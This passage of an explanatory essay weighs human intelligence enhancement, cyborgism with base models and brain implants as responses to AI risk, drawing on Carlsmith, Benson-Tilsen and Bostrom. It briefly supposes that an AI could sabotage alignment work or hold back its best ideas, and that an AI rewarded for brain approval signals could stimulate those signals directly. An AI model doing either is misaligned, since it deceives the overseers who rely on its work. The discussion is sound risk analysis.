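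This is strong evidence that AI can do alignment research when it has a score to improve. Carlsmith expects more trouble with conceptual research, which people can check only by thinking about it. An AI might also sabotage such work or hold back its best ideas, and people would find it hard to notice. Enhanced thinkers would be most useful for this kind of research. But Carlsmith expects AI's experimental work to produce better ways of checking its conceptual work, and that could happen long before any enhanced child grows up.

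### Would smarter people govern AI better?

Enhanced people might reduce the danger even if they never solved alignment. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, suggests they could design better treaties, policies and professional rules. They might also speed up medicine and science so much that there would be less reason to rush towards superhuman AI.

*HIA and X-risk part 1* (Benson-Tilsen, 2025) makes a longer case for human intelligence amplification (HIA), starting with the reversal test, which Bostrom helped to devise. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level of human intelligence happened to be the best one, so making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk.

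More specifically, he argues that good outcomes require more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but helping the patient that way takes a surgeon's knowledge. If safe AI is similarly harder to build than dangerous AI, extra intelligence should help more with building safe AI than with building dangerous AI. He also expects cleverer heads of AI companies to take the danger more seriously. Researchers would also find it harder to dismiss warnings from many people who were obviously cleverer than they were.

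These arguments assume that AGI would kill everyone unless someone had solved alignment. People who think that outcome unlikely would expect less benefit from augmentation, although faster medical research would still be worth having.

Benson-Tilsen then tried in *HIA and X-risk part 2* to list every reason he might be wrong. One reason weakens the reversal test. Laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, so a sudden change in ability might make society worse at controlling dangerous technology. In that case, the present level of intelligence would be better than expected by chance.

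Another problem is that clever people can lack good judgement. Benson-Tilsen imagines a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength but not the self-control. A reader of his list pointed out that millions of people already have IQs above 145, and almost none of them are doing anything about the risk from AI. Von Neumann is a worrying example because he favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Benson-Tilsen replied that enhancement would probably still be valuable, but that the upbringing and culture of enhanced children would matter a great deal.

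Governing AI may also depend less on new ideas than research does. Someone has to explain the danger to politicians, who need time to understand it and negotiate with each other. Benson-Tilsen notes that most people alive today would get little enhancement, so they wouldn't do any of this faster. Smarter advisers might write a better treaty but couldn't make a reluctant government sign it.

### Would enhancement speed up AI even more?

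Enhanced people might also choose to build AI. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expected cognitive enhancement to speed up both AI and the work of controlling it. If it sped up everything equally, the same events would happen sooner, so the effect on risk depends on which kinds of progress it speeds up most.

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's central argument, gives arguments for and against slowing down cognitive enhancement. Enhancement could lead to superintelligence, but it could also prepare people for it.

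Bostrom separates risks that build up while people wait, such as an asteroid strike, from risks that come with a single transition. He puts the arrival of superintelligence mainly in the second group, where preparation reduces the risk but going faster doesn't. Nobody can learn from earlier superintelligences, so preparing for one depends heavily on foresight, whereas AI can advance through faster chips and trial and error. This favours enhancement, because smarter people might be good at foresight.

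A simple model shows how much depends on relative speed. Suppose that when enhanced people start work, alignment would take another *S* years at the old pace and dangerous AI another *A* years. Enhancement makes alignment research *s* times faster and AI research *a* times faster, and governments pause AI research for *P* years. Alignment comes first if

$$\frac{S}{s}<P+\frac{A}{a}$$

With *S* = 30 and *A* = 10, the pause would have to last at least as long as the last column shows.

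| Effect of enhancement | Years to solve alignment | Years to dangerous AI, without a pause | Pause needed (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Both kinds of research twice as fast | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Only AI research twice as fast | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| AI research twice as fast, alignment six times | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Speeding up both equally would help only if there were a pause, because it would halve the time governments have to hold AI back. Without a pause, dangerous AI would still come first. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that enhancement needs to be combined with a halt. The model also assumes that dangerous AI is still ten years away when the enhanced people start work, which could itself require a long earlier pause.

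Benson-Tilsen gives several reasons to fear that AI research would gain more from enhanced people than alignment research would. He divides AI research into "Red" research, large training runs based on proven ideas, and "Blue" research, which is exploratory. Blue research depends more on difficult ideas, so smarter people would speed it up more. It is also harder to regulate, because someone can do it on an ordinary computer, whereas a government can find a large data centre. Red research needs fewer new ideas, but its high salaries and status could attract many enhanced people.

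Alignment research may also be harder to divide among many people. A new training method can often be combined with existing ones, so many teams can make progress at once. Ideas in alignment more often show that an approach won't work, and each researcher has to understand many of these ideas before contributing. Benson-Tilsen therefore expects alignment to benefit mainly from extremely clever people, while AI research would also benefit from a larger number of fairly clever ones. Embryo selection, with its small average gains, would mostly produce fairly clever people.

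He replies that if society steers its cleverest people into dangerous work, fixing that is another hard problem that needs more intelligence. This works only if enhanced people fix it before the dangerous work succeeds. A better reply is that AI already does a growing share of AI research, so by the time enhanced children grow up, a few hundred extra researchers may do little to speed up AI progress. But if AI has also taken over alignment research by then, they may add little to that either.

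### Cyborgism

People could avoid the long wait for enhancement by using AI to extend their own thinking. *Cyborgism*, a proposal from the early days of ChatGPT, recommends doing this with base models, without handing the work to agents. Base models are language models trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. A base model can continue almost any text in many different ways, but it easily drifts off topic because it has no steady aim of its own.

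In this proposal, the person supplies the aim. She writes the start of an argument in a program called Loom, which has the model produce several continuations. She chooses one, edits it if she likes, and asks for more. This builds a tree of text, and she can cut off bad branches or go back to an earlier fork. With practice, she learns how the model tends to respond, which helps her steer it.

Steering this way takes very little bandwidth. Choosing one of eight continuations conveys at most three bits, and 20 such choices pick out one path from about a billion billion. But she reads only 160 passages along the way, so she can easily miss better paths. If each passage had 100 words, reading them all would take over an hour and leave her with a 2,000-word text.

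*Cyborgism* lists three ways the plan could fail. It might not speed up alignment research much, since the evidence that it works is mostly anecdotal. It might also improve AI in dangerous ways, because making a tool more useful often means giving it goals. A missile that corrects its own course, for example, is more accurate but takes over part of the aiming. Records of how a skilled person steers a model would also be ideal for training an AI to steer itself.

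The proposal's supporters worry most that AI developers could use the same tools to make AI more capable. They suggest keeping the tools private if necessary and dropping any work that looks too risky. However, keeping the tools private would limit their benefit, because fewer alignment researchers could use them.

Companies built agents anyway, and a researcher who chooses text passage by passage will rarely produce as much as one who delegates to agents. But she sees the reasoning develop and practises her own judgement throughout, so the method may still suit conceptual problems, where a polished but wrong answer is especially hard to catch. Nobody has shown that it produces better alignment research than agents do.

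### Would a brain implant tie AI to human aims?

Some people want a closer connection than Loom offers. *We have to Upgrade*, a forum post from 2023, argues that people can have a good future only if they become superintelligent themselves, probably through brain-computer interfaces. The author guessed that this would take about 15 years and that people would lose control of AI in about six. By those estimates, the upgrade would come about nine years too late unless people slowed AI down or sped up work on implants.

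It is also unclear how an implant would give an AI human aims. An implant could help people explain what they want, since brain signals might convey more than words. But as one reply to the post points out, an advanced AI that was trying to help would already understand people very well from speech. Clearer instructions also wouldn't make an AI helpful if it wasn't trying to help.

More ambitiously, the brain could supply the AI's motives. The post's author imagines a much larger artificial mind in which people act as something like the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion. For that to work, engineers would have to build an AI that reliably served what those people wanted, which is the alignment problem again. If they rewarded the AI for producing signals of approval in the brain, and it could also stimulate the brain, it might learn to trigger those signals directly. The same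 reply says nobody should give an untrusted AI access to human brains.

The most useful suggestion in the replies to *We have to Upgrade* is that implants could help people trust each other. If implants could show whether someone was telling the truth, the leaders of the United States and China could prove that they meant to keep a treaty on AI. No implant can do this yet, and a leader who meant to keep a treaty could later change her mind. But it is at least clear how this use would lower the risk, and it doesn't require the AI to be aligned already.

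### Who would keep enhanced people in check?

Yudkowsky and Soares call people "pre-aligned" because even the cleverest share the basic social motives of everyone else. They expect modest enhancement to leave those motives intact. Carlsmith is less sure, because changing the brain might also change a person's values, and ordinary human values may not be safe enough anyway. He thinks we feel comfortable around other people largely because society limits what any one person can do. History gives little reason to think people would refuse to take over if they had a good chance of succeeding.

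Enhanced people would also be harder to control than a well-designed AI might be. A developer might want an AI that accepts correction and lets people switch it off, but Carlsmith notes that few people would put up with such treatment. Enhanced people would have good moral reasons to resist it.

These problems would be worse with emulations, which, like AI, could run fast and be copied. Shulman (2010), in *Whole brain emulation and the evolution of superorganisms*, argues that competition could favour groups of related copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups could be extremely capable and well coordinated, and might override everyone else's values. An inaccurate emulation might also lack human motives from the start.

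Research on emulation could also hasten AI. A reply to *We have to Upgrade* warns that scientists might learn enough about parts of the brain to build a new kind of AI before they could emulate any particular person. *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book, adds that the world might have to get through two dangerous transitions, one to emulations and another to AI. The first would probably be safer than going straight to AI, but the effect on total risk is unclear.

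Supporters of enhancement disagree about how to prevent a small enhanced group from seizing power. Yudkowsky and Soares, who concede that the worry is reasonable, would start with visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly, and have them work in an institution with good incentives. Benson-Tilsen thinks restricting enhancement to selected people would be largely unworkable and ethically fraught, so he assumes everyone could have it. Open access would spread power more widely, but it would also give enhancement to people who wanted to build dangerous AI. Embryo selection fits Yudkowsky and Soares's plan badly because nobody can check an embryo for altruism, though an institution could still choose carefully among enhanced people once they were adults.

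Even open access might not be equal in practice. One critic, commenting on *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen's 2026 appeal for funding, imagines that Bulgaria embraces genetic enhancement while Romania bans it. The critic says history suggests that Bulgarians would come to see Romanians as inferior and treat them that way. Others object that such proposals revive eugenics. Benson-Tilsen opposes any pressure on parents and wants the technology to be cheap and widely available. He also expects enhanced children to vary too much to form a distinct group. That is plausible for small gains, but much less plausible for the gain of seven standard deviations he hopes for.

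Another commenter on the appeal suggested removing lead from children's surroundings, which they said could raise IQ for less than a dollar a point. Embryo selection for a gain of 2 to 7 points costs roughly $860 to $3,000 a point at Nucleus's price of about $6,000, before the cost of IVF. Reducing lead exposure would mainly help poor children, and nobody would need to choose whose mind to improve. Benson-Tilsen agreed that removing lead could be an excellent use of money, but it wouldn't produce the exceptionally clever people he thinks the world needs.
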